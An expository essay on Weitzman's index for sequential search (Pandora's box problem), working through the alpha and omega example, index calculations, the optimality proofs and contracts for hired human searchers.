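# Weitzman's index for sequential search, and its use in contracts for agents who search

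## The search problem and the people in it

Sequential search is the problem of choosing one of several options when their values are uncertain and it costs money to learn them. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, give the examples of a company that pays for on-site interviews before it hires, and of a student with several university offers who visits the campuses before accepting one. More investigation leads to a better choice but costs more, so the searcher has to decide which option to investigate next and when to stop. The economist Martin Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, gave the problem the form that economists and computer scientists still use, and solved it. He described the options as closed boxes and the searcher as Pandora, and much of the later literature keeps the name. Each box represents a project, which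 is an option with a known investigation cost and a known distribution of payoffs.

The searcher faces *n* projects. Investigating project *i* costs c_i and reveals its payoff x_i. Beforehand she knows only the payoff's probability distribution, which may differ from project to project. The payoffs are independent, so she learns nothing about one project by investigating another. She investigates one project at a time, pays for each investigation when she makes it, and may stop whenever she likes. She then keeps only the best payoff she has found, or a fallback of zero if she has found nothing better. She may not take a project she has not investigated. She wants to maximize the expected value of the payoff she keeps minus her total search costs.

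To keep the best payoff rather than just the latest, a searcher needs recall, the right to go back and take a payoff found earlier. Kohn and Shavell (1974), in *The Theory of Search*, consider recall appropriate for a shopper when store prices are fixed, but unrealistic for a job-seeker who must accept an offer at once or lose it to someone else. Weitzman assumes recall throughout.

### Alpha and omega

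Weitzman's own example has two projects. The research department of a large organisation must find a cheaper way to make some product, and two technologies, alpha and omega, look promising. The payoff of each is the saving it would bring, which nobody will know until the department has done the development work. Both technologies make the same product, so the organisation will use only one of them even if it develops both. In the original, development also takes time and the organisation discounts later savings at 10 per cent a period. Beyhaghi and Cai leave time out, which keeps the arithmetic short and gives these figures:

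| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of investigation | 15 | 20 |
| Possible payoffs | 100 or 55, each with chance 0.5 | 240 with chance 0.2, otherwise 0 |
| Expected payoff | 77.5 | 48 |
| Expected payoff minus cost | 62.5 | 28 |

Either project is worth investigating on its own. If the department could afford to investigate only one, it should choose alpha, which is worth 62.5 against omega's 28. Alpha is also cheaper to investigate, its payoff varies less, and it always brings in at least 55. Weitzman wrote that alpha dominates omega "by any of the standard economic criteria", and he supposed that most economists or engineers would guess that the department should develop alpha first.

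But the department may investigate both, so it has to compare whole plans. Suppose it begins with alpha and finds a saving of 55. It can stop there or pay 20 to investigate omega, which has one chance in five of raising the saving from 55 to 240. That is an average improvement of 37, well above the cost, so the department should go on. If omega turns out to be worthless, recall allows the department to return to the 55, which leaves it with 20 after paying for both investigations. Deciding which of the two to investigate first is harder than deciding whether to go on.

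### Why trying every plan is hopeless

With two projects and two possible payoffs each, the problem can be solved by hand because the department has only nine plans to compare. One is to do nothing. Four start with alpha and then, for each of alpha's two results, either stop or go on to omega. The other four start with omega and continue in the same way. A third project with two possible payoffs raises the number of plans to 244, a fourth to 238,145, and a fifth to about 284 billion.

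Part of this growth comes from the number of orders in which one could investigate *n* projects, which is *n* factorial, or *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. Ten projects allow 3,628,800 orders. A plan must also specify what to do after every result, because the choice of the next project might depend on what the earlier ones turned out to be worth. Beyhaghi and Cai point out that it is not even clear at first sight that one could write down the best plan in a reasonable amount of space.

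Dynamic programming, the standard shortcut for problems of this kind, works backwards from the last decision. Money already spent is gone whatever the searcher does next, and the payoffs are independent, so the only thing that matters about the past is the best payoff found so far, *y*. Let V(S, y) be the value of continuing in the best possible way when S is the set of projects not yet investigated. Then

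V(S, y) = max { y, max over i in S of [ −c_i + E V(S without i, max(y, x_i)) ] }

where E stands for the expected value over the possible payoffs of project *i*. The first term is the value of stopping with *y*. The second is the value of paying for the most promising next project and carrying on as well as possible from there. One can solve this for every set containing a single project, then for every pair, and so on upwards.

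The method takes far fewer steps than comparing all plans, but still too many, since thirty projects have more than a billion subsets and each subset needs a solution at every possible *y*. Weitzman thought the computation "a combinatoric task of unwieldy proportions" unless there are very few boxes. He also objected that the solution in this form is just a list of what to do in every situation. Someone who had computed it would know what to do next but would not have learned a general principle for ranking projects.

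### What economists knew before 1979

Search theory was then less than twenty years old. McMillan and Rothschild (1994), in *Search*, trace it to a 1961 paper by George Stigler on the economics of information. In what they call the classical search problem, the searcher pays a fixed cost for each draw from the same distribution. The projects are in effect identical, so the searcher only has to decide when to stop.

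McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, worked this out for an unemployed worker who knows the distribution of wages for his skills and pays a constant cost for each offer. The worker should reject every offer below "a single critical number" and accept any offer above it. At the critical number, the cost of one more offer equals the expected gain from it. For example, if offers are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and each costs 8 to generate, the critical number is 60. The next offer has a 0.4 chance of exceeding 60, and offers above 60 exceed it by 20 on average, so the expected gain is 8. McCall also showed that a worker should not search at all if his critical number is below what he gets by staying out of the labour market, and used this result to explain "discouraged" workers.

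Recall makes no difference in the classical problem. The worker's situation is the same after a rejection as before it, so his critical number does not change and an offer he has turned down never becomes attractive. When projects differ, the searcher can run out of good prospects and return to an earlier result, as the department does when omega fails after alpha has yielded 55.

Kohn and Shavell extended the cutoff to much more general conditions, in which the searcher may be averse to risk and may learn about the distribution while sampling from it. There is still a single "switchpoint" at every stage. The searcher continues if the best option in hand is worth less than the switchpoint and stops if it is worth more. The switchpoint can move as the searcher learns. Their framework also allows the searcher to sample the most promising sources first, but it takes that order as given and does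 not show how to determine which sources are the most promising.

A few results did deal with order. Ross (1969), in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, studied an object hidden in one of several boxes, which differ in search cost and in the chance that a search will find the object if it is there. The best strategy either searches a box with the highest probability of success per unit of cost or never searches such a box. Another classic problem concerns a gold-mining machine that may break down after each mine. The best choice is to go next to the mine with the most gold per unit of breakdown probability. These rules applied only to particular structures, and economists had no general rule for projects that differ in cost and in their whole range of payoffs.

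Weitzman gave each project its own cutoff, which depends only on that project's cost and payoff distribution. This cutoff, called the project's index, is the sure payoff that would leave a searcher indifferent between taking it and investigating the project once. Under a procedure he named Pandora's rule, the indices determine the order in which to investigate projects and when to stop, so a choice among billions of plans reduces to *n* separate calculations, one per project. Weitzman warned that the result depends heavily on his assumptions, and researchers are still altering them one at a time. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) lists work on correlated payoffs, on searchers who may take a project without investigating it, and on searchers who must accept or reject each payoff as soon as they see it.

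### Paying someone else to search

So far, the searcher has borne the costs and kept the payoff. Often, though, one party searches and another receives the payoff. *Designing Exploration Contracts* (Hoefer, Schecker and Schewior, 2024) describes a house buyer who cannot judge a building's true value and leaves the inspections to an estate agent. *Sequential Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger, 2024) describes a company that engages a recruiter, who may interview several candidates before choosing one. Economists call the party who wants the result the principal and the party who searches for them the agent. The difficulty between them, according to the general account in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), is that the principal enjoys the reward while the agent bears the cost.

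Suppose the organisation in Weitzman's example closes its research department and hires an outside contractor. The contractor bears the search costs, 15 for alpha and 20 for omega, and hands over one finished process. The company can measure what that process saves, but it cannot tell whether the contractor tried one technology or both, or which came first. This is hidden search, in which the principal sees the result the agent presents but not which projects the agent investigated. Ulbricht (2016), in *Optimal delegated search with adverse selection and moral hazard*, says hidden search is common because some search consists of thinking, which nobody can watch, and some leaves only soft evidence that the agent could easily manipulate, such as an estate agent's word that a buyer was genuine.

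If the company could verify each investigation, it could refund the costs. The contractor would break even under every plan and have no reason to depart from the one the company prefers. But the search is hidden, so the company can base payments only on results.

The contract must also satisfy limited liability, which means that the agent never has to pay the principal. Without this restriction, the company could sell the contractor the right to the entire saving for a lump sum. The contractor would then pay all the search costs and keep all the payoff, so it would search exactly as the company would have done. Few recruiters or small laboratories could afford such a sum, and Dütting and colleagues defend the assumption partly because it excludes trivial and unrealistic solutions like this one.

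The company must still choose what to pay for results, and it can easily choose badly. If it offers 10 for any process that saves money, the contractor does not start, because alpha is certain to qualify but costs 15, and omega costs 20 and qualifies only one time in five. At a fee of 30, the contractor develops alpha, makes a profit of 15 and stops. If alpha's saving turns out to be only 55, the company would want the contractor to go on to omega, but the contractor would bear the cost of 20 and still receive only 30. If the company instead pays 120 for a saving above 200 and nothing for smaller savings, the contractor begins with omega, because a one-in-five chance of 120 is worth 24, which covers the cost of 20. It never develops alpha. The projects are the same under both contracts, so the change in payments alone has changed where the contractor starts. Unless the two orders are equally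 good for the company, one of these starting points is a mistake.

Such contracts are usually measured against the first best, which is what the principal would get by searching optimally in person and paying the costs. An agent who cares only about money will not work for an expected payment below his expected costs, so no contract with him can leave the principal with more than the first best. In the example, the first best is at least 62.5, since the company could develop only alpha. The flat fee of 30 leaves the company 47.5 on average, and the bonus of 120 leaves it 24.

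Stopping too soon also shows up in data on house sales. Ulbricht cites a 2008 study in which Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson compared the homes that estate agents sold for clients with the homes they sold for themselves. The agents' own homes sold for 3.7 per cent more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. An agent paid a small percentage of the price gains little by holding out for a better buyer, so hidden search would produce this pattern, but it may not be the whole explanation. The gaps were wider where the local housing stock was more varied and owners could learn less from earlier sales, which Levitt and Syverson took as a sign that the agents' better information mattered. In Ulbricht's own model the two problems make each other worse, and an agent who searches unseen and knows more about the prospects almost surely stops too early. Durandard, Vaidya and Xu (2025), in *Robust Contracting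 for Sequential Search*, likewise design contracts to prevent early stopping, for a principal who knows only one of the agent's projects.

Designing a good contract looks harder than planning a good search. The textbook method is to find, for each action open to the agent, the lowest payments that would make him choose it, and then pick the action that leaves the principal with the most. Here an action is an entire search plan, and Hoefer and colleagues note that there are at least *n* factorial plans. Like Ezra and colleagues, they avoid checking every plan by looking at the contract from the agent's side. An agent who knows what he will receive for each possible result, and what each investigation will cost him, faces Pandora's problem himself, with payments in place of payoffs.

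## Computing a project's index

Anyone who faces Pandora's problem, whether an owner or a hired agent, computes each project's index before paying to investigate any of them.

### The equation

Suppose the searcher already holds a sure payoff z and only one project is left. She can stop and keep z, or she can pay the cost c and then keep whichever is larger, z or the project's payoff x. If x turns out higher than z, investigating has improved her position by x − z. If x is lower, recall lets her fall back on z, and she has lost only the cost. On average, investigating therefore leaves her with

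z + E[max(0, x − z)] − c

and stopping leaves her with z. She is indifferent when the two are equal, that is, when

c = E[max(0, x − z)].

The index is the z that solves this equation.

Project alpha costs 15 to investigate and pays 100 or 55 with equal probability. A searcher who already has 60 would gain 40 half the time, an average of 20, so she should investigate. If she has 80, she would gain 20 half the time, an average of 10, so she should not. At 70 the average gain is 15, equal to the cost, so alpha's index is 70.

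Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016), in *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search*, interpret the same number as a price. Their searcher is a bidder who must pay to find out what a good is worth to her. The index is the highest price at which she would still investigate the good if she were certain she could buy it at that price. They call it the strike price, the term for the fixed price at which the holder of a stock option may buy the stock.

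If the cost is positive and the average payoff is finite, the equation has exactly one solution. Scully and Terenin (2025) show this in *The Gittins Index*, a tutorial on the wider family of indices that includes Weitzman's, using the shape of the right-hand side, which is the average improvement. When z rises a little, the improvement x − z shrinks by the same amount wherever the payoff is above z, and stays at zero everywhere else. The average improvement therefore falls at a rate equal to the chance that the payoff exceeds z, until z reaches the highest possible payoff and the average improvement is zero. As z falls, the average improvement grows without limit. Because it has no jumps, it equals any given positive cost at exactly one value of z.

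### Projects with a short list of payoffs

When a project has a finite list of possible payoffs, the searcher can find the index without trial and error. She sorts the payoffs from the top and forms groups: the highest payoff alone, then the highest two, then the highest three, and so on. For each group she computes

(sum of probability × payoff over the group − c) ÷ total probability of the group.

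This formula assumes that the payoffs in the group, and no others, are above z. She then has to check that the result is lower than every payoff in the group and at least as high as the next payoff on the list, which is true for exactly one group.

| Project | Top group | Calculation | Result | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 100 | (50 − 15) ÷ 0.5 | 70 | Yes |
| Alpha | 100 and 55 | (77.5 − 15) ÷ 1 | 62.5 | No, 55 is below 62.5 |
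| Omega | 240 | (48 − 20) ÷ 0.2 | 140 | Yes |
| Omega | 240 and 0 | (48 − 20) ÷ 1 | 28 | No, 0 is below 28 |

Alpha's index is 70 and omega's is 140. The two rejected results, 62.5 for alpha and 28 for omega, are the projects' expected payoffs minus their costs. Alpha's expected net payoff is more than twice omega's, but under Pandora's rule, the search starts with omega because its index is twice as high.

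In both projects, and in general, the correct result is the larger one. Gergatsouli and Tzamos (2023), in *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations*, prove this for the mirror-image problem, in which the searcher wants the lowest price and the index is the smallest such ratio. It holds because, when z is the true index, the payoffs above z together contribute an average improvement of exactly c. Leaving one of them out lowers the total, and so does adding a payoff below z, because its improvement is negative. Every other group therefore contributes less than c, and its ratio is no higher than the index.

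The right group can include more than the top payoff. For example, a project might cost 12 and pay 100 with chance 0.1, 80 with chance 0.4 and 20 with chance 0.5. The three ratios are −20, 60 and 40, so the index is 60. The payoff of 100 is too rare to justify the cost by itself, so the right group also includes 80.

A project's capped value is the smaller of its payoff and its index z. *Competitive Information Design for Pandora's Box* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2021) shows that the average capped value always equals the expected payoff minus the cost c, because the cap removes exactly the average improvement over z, which is c. This gives a quick way to check the arithmetic. For alpha, the average capped value is half of 70 plus half of 55, or 62.5. For omega, it is a fifth of 140, or 28.

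### Projects that succeed or fail

Many projects either succeed and pay R, with chance p, or fail and pay nothing. For these, Weitzman reduced the index to

z = R − c/p

provided the project is worth its cost. Omega's index is 240 − 20/0.2 = 140. The formula also works when failure pays something, as long as that payoff is no higher than the index, so alpha's is 100 − 15/0.5 = 70.

The term c/p is the average total cost of trying identical projects until one yields the payoff the searcher is holding out for. Weitzman shows that the index is what she would earn on average if she had an unlimited supply of identical projects and searched among them in the best way. Each omega has a one in five chance of success, so she would need to try five on average, at a total cost of 100, which would leave her 140 out of the 240. With alphas she would hold out for 100, which would take two attempts on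 average and cost 30, leaving her 70.

If two projects have the same expected payoff minus cost, the one with the smaller chance of success has the higher index. If all projects have the same R, the one with the greatest chance of success per unit of cost has the highest index. Ross's earlier rule for finding a hidden object uses the same ratio.

### Continuous payoffs

If the payoff can take any value in a range, the average improvement becomes an integral. Suppose it is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The chance that it exceeds z is (100 − z)/100, and when it does, it exceeds z by (100 − z)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives

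c = (100 − z)²/200, so z = 100 − √(200c).

A cost of 8 gives an index of 60, the same as the critical number for McCall's job-seeker. The formula is valid for costs up to 50, the average payoff. For higher costs, the index is 50 − c, which is negative.

Researchers who estimate search models from data on shoppers usually assume normally distributed payoffs. Ursu, Seiler and Honka (2023), in *The Sequential Search Model*, give the index for that case as the mean plus m standard deviations, where m solves

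c/σ = φ(m) − m[1 − Φ(m)].

Here σ is the standard deviation, φ is the standard normal density and Φ(m) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below m. The equation has no closed-form solution for m, but m depends only on the ratio of cost to standard deviation, so one table of values works for every project. If the cost is about 0.4 standard deviations, m is zero and the index equals the mean. If the cost is 0.083 standard deviations, the index is one standard deviation above the mean.

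For distributions with no convenient formula, Scully and Terenin recommend bisection. The searcher picks a z that is clearly too low and one that is clearly too high, computes the average improvement at the midpoint, and keeps the half that must contain the solution. Each step halves the possible error, and because the average improvement falls as z rises, bisection cannot converge to a wrong value.

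### Free projects and hopeless ones

When the cost is zero, every z at or above the project's highest possible payoff solves the equation, because the project cannot improve on any of them. Ding and colleagues set the index of a free project to infinity, so the searcher always investigates it first. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) defines the index as the smallest non-negative z at which the average improvement does not exceed the cost. For a free project, this is the highest possible payoff. The searcher earns the same under either convention, because she can investigate a free project early at no cost and loses nothing by skipping it once she holds a payoff it cannot beat.

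A project whose cost exceeds its expected payoff has a negative index if its payoffs are never negative. A searcher with a fallback of zero should skip it. Omega's index becomes negative when its cost exceeds 48. The short formula R − c/p is then wrong, because a failure's payoff of zero is now greater than z and belongs in the group. At a cost of 60, the formula gives −60, but the true index is 48 − 60 = −12. Taking the largest ratio still gives the correct index. The definition in *A more general Pandora's rule?* would raise the index to zero. Ding and colleagues end the search as soon as the next index is zero or less, which is correct under both definitions.

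### Delay and interest

In Weitzman's original example, alpha takes one period to develop and omega takes two, and the interest rate is 10 per cent a period. The searcher pays the cost at once but collects her payoff only when the search is over. Let β be the present value of one unit received after the project's development time, so that β is 1/1.1 for alpha and 1/1.21 for omega. A searcher with z in hand can take it now or pay c and receive the larger of z and x later. She is indifferent when

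c = β E[max(0, x − z)] − (1 − β) z.

The last term, which is new, is the interest she loses on z while she waits for the result. Because of this loss, even a free project has a single finite index if it involves a delay.

The procedure for a list of payoffs still works, with a small change to the ratio:

(β × sum of probability × payoff over the group − c) ÷ (1 − β + β × total probability of the group).

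For alpha, the top payoff alone gives (45.45 − 15) ÷ 0.545, or 55.8. For omega, it gives (39.67 − 20) ÷ 0.339, or 58.0. Omega still comes first, but its lead has shrunk from 70 to just over 2. Weitzman's values for the complete plans are also close, at 56.3 for starting with omega and 55.9 for starting with alpha.

Delay lowers omega's index more than alpha's, only partly because omega takes longer to develop. If omega also took a single period, its index would be 86.7, still far below 140. The other reason is that a searcher with unlimited identical projects would have to wait through five omegas on average to get a success, but only two alphas to get a 100.

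### What moves the index

Payoffs below the index have no effect on it. Alpha's lower payoff could be anything from 0 to 70 and its index would still be 70, although its expected payoff minus cost would range from 35 to 70. Weitzman explains that the searcher can investigate a project at any time, so the only reason to do it now is the chance of a result good enough to end the search. A lower payoff would not end the search whether it was 0 or 55, but the searcher could fall back on 55 later if the other projects turned out worse.

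Spreading a project's payoffs out while keeping their average the same raises its index or leaves it unchanged. Weitzman described the effect as an increase, while Ding and colleagues prove more carefully that the spread never lowers the index. Suppose alpha's payoff of 100 is replaced by an even chance of 80 or 120. Both are above alpha's index of 70, so the index stays at 70. With an even chance of 60 or 140, the index rises to 80, because the searcher benefits fully from the 140 but does not have to settle for the 60. A spread changes the index only if it moves some of the payoff from one side of the index to the other.

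The index also depends on how much an investigation reveals. In *Feasible Search Behavior*, Sato and Shirakawa (2026) study projects with two possible payoffs, where investigating a project may only partly indicate which payoff it will yield. If the investigation reveals nothing, the index is the expected payoff minus the cost. If it reveals everything, the index is the top payoff minus c/p, and partial information can produce any value in between. Omega's index could therefore be anywhere from 28 to 140, depending on how informative the development work is, while alpha's could only be between 62.5 and 70. Expected payoff minus cost understates omega's index so badly because the searcher has so much to learn about omega.

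Raising a project's cost lowers its index by more than the increase in cost. Each extra unit of cost lowers the index by 1 divided by the probability that the payoff exceeds the index, so omega's index falls by 5 and alpha's by 2. Omega's cost would have to rise from 20 to 34 for its index to fall to alpha's 70. Longer delays and higher interest rates also lower any positive index. Raising some payoffs without lowering others can raise the index but never lower it.

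Weitzman concluded that "low-probability high-payoff situations should be prime candidates for early investigation". This holds even though his searcher cares only about the average outcome and has no taste for risk. She can try the riskier project first because, if it fails, she can still turn to the safer one.

### Mistakes in ranking

Ranking projects by expected payoff minus cost is the most natural mistake, and it puts alpha first. A more sophisticated mistake is to rank them by how much each would be expected to add, after its cost, to the best payoff in hand. Scully and Terenin give an example in which both methods fail. The searcher holds a payoff of 10 and can investigate two projects at a cost of 1 each. One pays 14 with chance 0.5, the other pays 18 with chance 0.2, and each pays nothing otherwise.

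| | 14 with chance 0.5 | 18 with chance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff minus cost | 6 | 2.6 |
| Expected gain over the 10 in hand, after cost | 1 | 0.6 |
| Index | 12 | 13 |
| Value of starting here | 11.3 | 11.4 |

Someone who compared 6 and 2.6 with the 10 in hand would stop at once, which is a mistake because she keeps the 10 if the project fails. If she chose by expected gain, she would correctly continue but would investigate the wrong project first. Expected gain measures each project only against the 10 she has now. A project's index is the payoff in hand at which it would no longer be worth investigating. With 12.5 in hand, for example, she would still investigate the second project but not the first. Choosing by expected gain loses only 0.1 here, but Scully and Terenin cite an example by Sahil Singla in which the gap between it and the best plan can be arbitrarily large.

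People also mistake the index for a measure of a project's value. Omega is the project to investigate first, but losing alpha would cost the organisation more. Alpha is also the technology the organisation will probably end up using, since omega fails four times in five. A manager who sold the project with the lower index would therefore sell alpha, which is the wrong choice.

### If omega's chance of success is wrong

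Omega's index depends on an estimate that it will succeed one time in five. The probability of a rare success is hard to estimate, and the term c/p makes the index especially sensitive to errors in small values of p.

| Omega's chance of success | Index without delay (alpha: 70) | Index with delay (alpha: 55.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40 | −0.2 |
| 0.15 | 106.7 | 32.8 |
| 0.20 | 140 | 58.0 |
| 0.25 | 160 | 77.8 |
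| 0.30 | 173.3 | 93.7 |

Underestimating omega's chance of success changes its index more than overestimating it by the same amount. Without delay, lowering the chance from 0.20 to 0.10 reduces the index by 100, while raising it to 0.30 adds only 33. Even so, the ranking is fairly safe in this version, because omega stays ahead until its chance of success falls below 2/17, or about 0.118. With Weitzman's delays and interest, the two projects tie when omega's chance is about 0.195, so an overestimate of half a percentage point is enough to put them in the wrong order. Nobody can forecast the success of an untried technology that precisely.

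Developing projects in the wrong order may cost little. Suppose there is no delay and the department believes omega's chance of success is 0.20 when it is really 0.10. It develops omega first, then alpha if omega fails, and earns 60.25 on average. With the correct figure it would have developed only alpha and earned 62.5 on average, so the error costs it 2.25. Banihashem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pandora with Inaccurate Priors*, prove a general limit on such losses for payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the searcher's estimate of the chance that a payoff falls below any given level is never off by more than ε, she loses on average at most a constant times ε times the number of projects by following the indices computed from her estimates. Because the limit grows with the number of projects, small errors could add up to a serious loss over a long list, but the risk is much smaller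 for a department with two technologies.

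## Running the search, and why the rule is optimal

Once the searcher has computed the indices, she can follow Pandora's rule without any further planning:

1. List the projects in descending order of index.
2. Compare the best payoff in hand with the highest index left on the list. At the start, the payoff in hand is the fallback of zero.
3. If the payoff is higher, or the list is empty, stop and take the payoff.
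4. Otherwise, investigate the project at the top of the list, cross it off and return to step 2.

If two of these numbers tie, both choices are equally good. Her results determine when she stops, but they never change the order of the search. As she works down the list, the highest remaining index falls and her best payoff so far can only rise, so she becomes willing to stop for a payoff she would not have settled for earlier. A saving of 100 from alpha would not end the search while omega, with its index of 140, was still on the list, but it does once omega has failed.

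### Every branch of the example

The department develops omega first. If omega saves 240, the department stops, because 240 is above alpha's index of 70. If omega fails, it saves nothing, so the department develops alpha and uses whatever alpha yields.

Suppose the department began with alpha instead. Both of alpha's possible payoffs are below 140, so the department would do best to develop omega next whichever payoff it found, as Beyhaghi and Cai point out. For every combination of results, the table shows the saving the department uses minus the search costs it has paid.

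| Omega's payoff | Alpha's payoff | Chance | Omega first | Alpha first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 100 | 0.1 | 240 − 20 = 220 | 240 − 35 = 205 |
| 240 | 55 | 0.1 | 240 − 20 = 220 | 240 − 35 = 205 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.4 | 100 − 35 = 65 | 100 − 35 = 65 |
| 0 | 55 | 0.4 | 55 − 35 = 20 | 55 − 35 = 20 |
| Average | | | 78 | 75 |

Starting with omega is worth 3 more on average and is at least as good in every row. Omega is risky, but the department takes that risk under both plans.

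The stopping rule matters more in Weitzman's original version, where delay and interest reduce omega's index to 58.0, between alpha's two payoffs. A department that starts with alpha should stop if it finds 100 and go on to omega if it finds 55. Weitzman's figures agree with this, since going on is worth 85.8 to a department with 100 in hand and 56 to one with 55.

### Why the riskier project goes first

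In every row of the table, the department ends up using the same technology under both plans, so the average saving is 110 either way and only the search costs differ. If the department starts with alpha, it always pays for both projects, which costs 35. If it starts with omega, it pays 20, plus another 15 if omega fails, for an average of 32. The difference of 3 is alpha's cost multiplied by the one-in-five chance that the department avoids it.

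The department tries omega first because, if omega succeeds, the department doesn't have to pay for alpha. If it started with alpha, it would still pay for omega, because omega is worth trying even when alpha yields a saving of 100.

Singla (2022), in *Pandora’s Box and Index Policies*, gives a smaller example with two projects that each cost 1 to investigate. One pays 4 or nothing with equal chance, and the other pays 2 for certain, so both have an expected payoff minus cost of 1. Starting with the uncertain project is worth 1.5, because half the time it pays 4 and the search ends. Starting with the certain one is worth only 1, whether or not the searcher then investigates the other.

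### Weitzman's proof: exchanging two projects

Weitzman proved by induction on the number of projects left to investigate that the rule is optimal. With one project left, the rule is correct by the definition of the index, since investigating is worth its cost exactly when the payoff in hand is below the project's index.

Now assume the rule is optimal whenever *m* projects are left, whatever payoff the searcher has in hand. Consider a searcher with *m* + 1 projects left and payoff y in hand, and let j be the project with the highest index, z_j.

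If y is at least z_j, she should stop. Suppose she investigated one more project. She would then have at least y in hand and *m* projects left, none with an index above y, so by assumption she should stop. But by the definition of the index, investigating one project and then stopping is no better than stopping at once. If y is below z_j, she should continue, because investigating j and then stopping is already better than stopping at once.

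The harder step is to show that she should begin with j. Suppose she begins with a project k with a lower index. That leaves *m* projects, so the best she can do afterwards is follow the rule, stopping if k's payoff is at least z_j and otherwise investigating j. Weitzman compares this with a plan in which she investigates j first and stops if its payoff is at least the highest index among the others. If not, she investigates k and then follows the rule.

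If both plans lead her to investigate both projects, she ends up with the same costs, the same best payoff and the same remaining projects, so the order makes no difference. The order matters only when one of the two projects pays enough for her to stop before investigating the other. Beginning with j saves the cost of investigating k when j pays well, while beginning with k saves the cost of investigating j only if k pays at least z_j, which is well above k's own index.

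To weigh these savings against each other, Weitzman writes out the value of each plan, uses the index equation to replace the costs, and subtracts. If there is no delay, it follows from his result that beginning with j is better by at least

P(x_j ≥ z_j) × E[max(0, min(x_k, z_j) − z_k)].

The first factor is the chance that j pays at least its index. The second is the average amount by which k's payoff exceeds k's index, ignoring any part of the payoff above z_j. Both are positive if investigations cost anything, so beginning with k cannot be optimal. The searcher should therefore begin with j and then, by assumption, follow the rule for the remaining *m* projects, which completes the induction. With omega as j and alpha as k, the expression equals 0.2 × 15 = 3, which is the difference between 78 and 75.

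Weitzman's argument also covers projects that take time, but he called it "quite technical" and left it to the end of his paper. It shows that any order other than the rule's can be improved, but it doesn't give a formula for the value of the best plan.

### A proof by selling the upside

Nearly forty years later, Kleinberg and colleagues published a shorter proof, for investigations without delay, that does provide such a formula. Singla explains it by imagining an investor who offers to pay for investigating a project in return for any part of the payoff above a cap. The searcher pays nothing and keeps the rest, which is the capped value. If the cap equals the project's index, the average excess over it equals the cost of investigation, so the deal is fair. For omega, the investor pays 20 for a one-in-five chance of receiving 100. For alpha, the investor pays 15 for an even chance of receiving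 30. A debt contract also splits a payoff at a set level, between principal and agent.

The searcher has in effect sold the investor a call option on the project, with the index as the strike price. The investor breaks even only if the searcher takes the project whenever it pays more than its index. If she takes another project instead, the investor has paid the inspection cost and receives nothing.

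The searcher does not need a real investor, because the deal is only a way of accounting for her costs. For project *i*, let κ_i be the capped value and b_i the excess over the index, so that x_i = κ_i + b_i and the average of b_i is c_i. Let I_i be 1 if she investigates the project and 0 if she does not, and let A_i be 1 if she takes it and 0 if she does not. Whatever plan she follows, she earns on average

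E[ Σ A_i x_i − Σ I_i c_i ].

She has to decide whether to investigate a project before she sees its payoff, so her decision cannot depend on the excess. The average cost she pays for the project, E[I_i] c_i, therefore equals E[I_i b_i]. Substituting this for the cost, and κ_i + b_i for the payoff, gives

E[ Σ A_i κ_i ] − E[ Σ (I_i − A_i) b_i ].

So her earnings are, on average, the capped value of the project she takes minus the excesses of all the projects she investigates but does not take. She takes at most one project, and an excess is never negative, so **no plan can give her more on average than the expected maximum of the capped values**. This maximum includes the fallback of zero.

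This step relies on the payoffs being independent. If alpha's result helped predict omega's, the department could develop omega only when a high payoff was likely. The average excess would then be more than the 20 that each attempt costs, and the bound could fail.

One reason Pandora's rule earns exactly the expected maximum is that the searcher never gives up an excess. When a project's payoff exceeds its index, it also exceeds every remaining index, so she stops searching. It exceeds every earlier payoff too, because an earlier payoff above this project's index would have ended the search before she reached it. She therefore takes the project.

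The rule also always leads her to the project with the highest capped value. If the project she takes paid no more than its index, its capped value is its full payoff. The other projects she investigated paid no more than this, and the projects she left alone have indices no higher than this, so none of them has a higher capped value. If the project she takes paid more than its index, its capped value is its index, and it was the last project she investigated. The projects she investigated earlier paid no more than that index, and the projects she left alone have indices no higher than it, so again none of them has a higher capped value.

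### Checking the bound on all nine plans

Omega's capped value is 140 with chance 0.2 and otherwise zero. Alpha's is 70 or 55, with an average of 62.5. Omega's 140 is higher than either of alpha's values and its zero is lower than both, so the expected maximum is

0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 28 + 50 = 78,

which matches the average over the branches. The same accounting explains the value of every plan open to the department.

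| Plan | Capped value of the project taken | Excess given up | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, then alpha if omega fails | 78 | 0 | 78 |
| Alpha, then omega in either case | 78 | 3 | 75 |
| Omega, then alpha in either case | 78 | 3 | 75 |
| Alpha, then omega only after 55 | 71 | 0 | 71 |
| Alpha, then omega only after 100 | 69.5 | 3 | 66.5 |
| Alpha only | 62.5 | 0 | 62.5 |
| Omega only | 28 | 0 | 28 |
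| Omega, then alpha only if omega succeeds | 28 | 3 | 25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A department that starts with alpha and always goes on to omega has a one in ten chance of finding 100 and then 240. When that happens, it gives up alpha's excess of 30, so it loses 3 on average. If it instead stops after finding 100, it never gives up an excess, but one time in ten it settles for a capped value of 70 when omega's would have been 140, so it loses 7 on average.

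The first best in the example is therefore 78, and the flat fee of 30 described earlier leaves the company 30.5 short of it.

The formula also makes it easy to value a longer list. Suppose the department could also investigate the project with three possible payoffs described earlier, whose index is 60. Its capped value is 60 or 20 with equal chance. The project can change the maximum only when omega fails and alpha yields 55, which happens four times in ten. In that case it raises the average maximum from 55 to 57.5, so the best plan is now worth 79.

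The same reasoning solves the dynamic programming equation that looked so unwieldy at the start. With y in hand and a set S of projects left, the value of continuing in the best way is

V(S, y) = E[ max(y, the highest κ_i in S) ].

For example, if a department has found 100 at alpha and can still investigate omega, its position is worth 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 100 = 108. This is more than the 100 it would get by stopping, so it should investigate omega.

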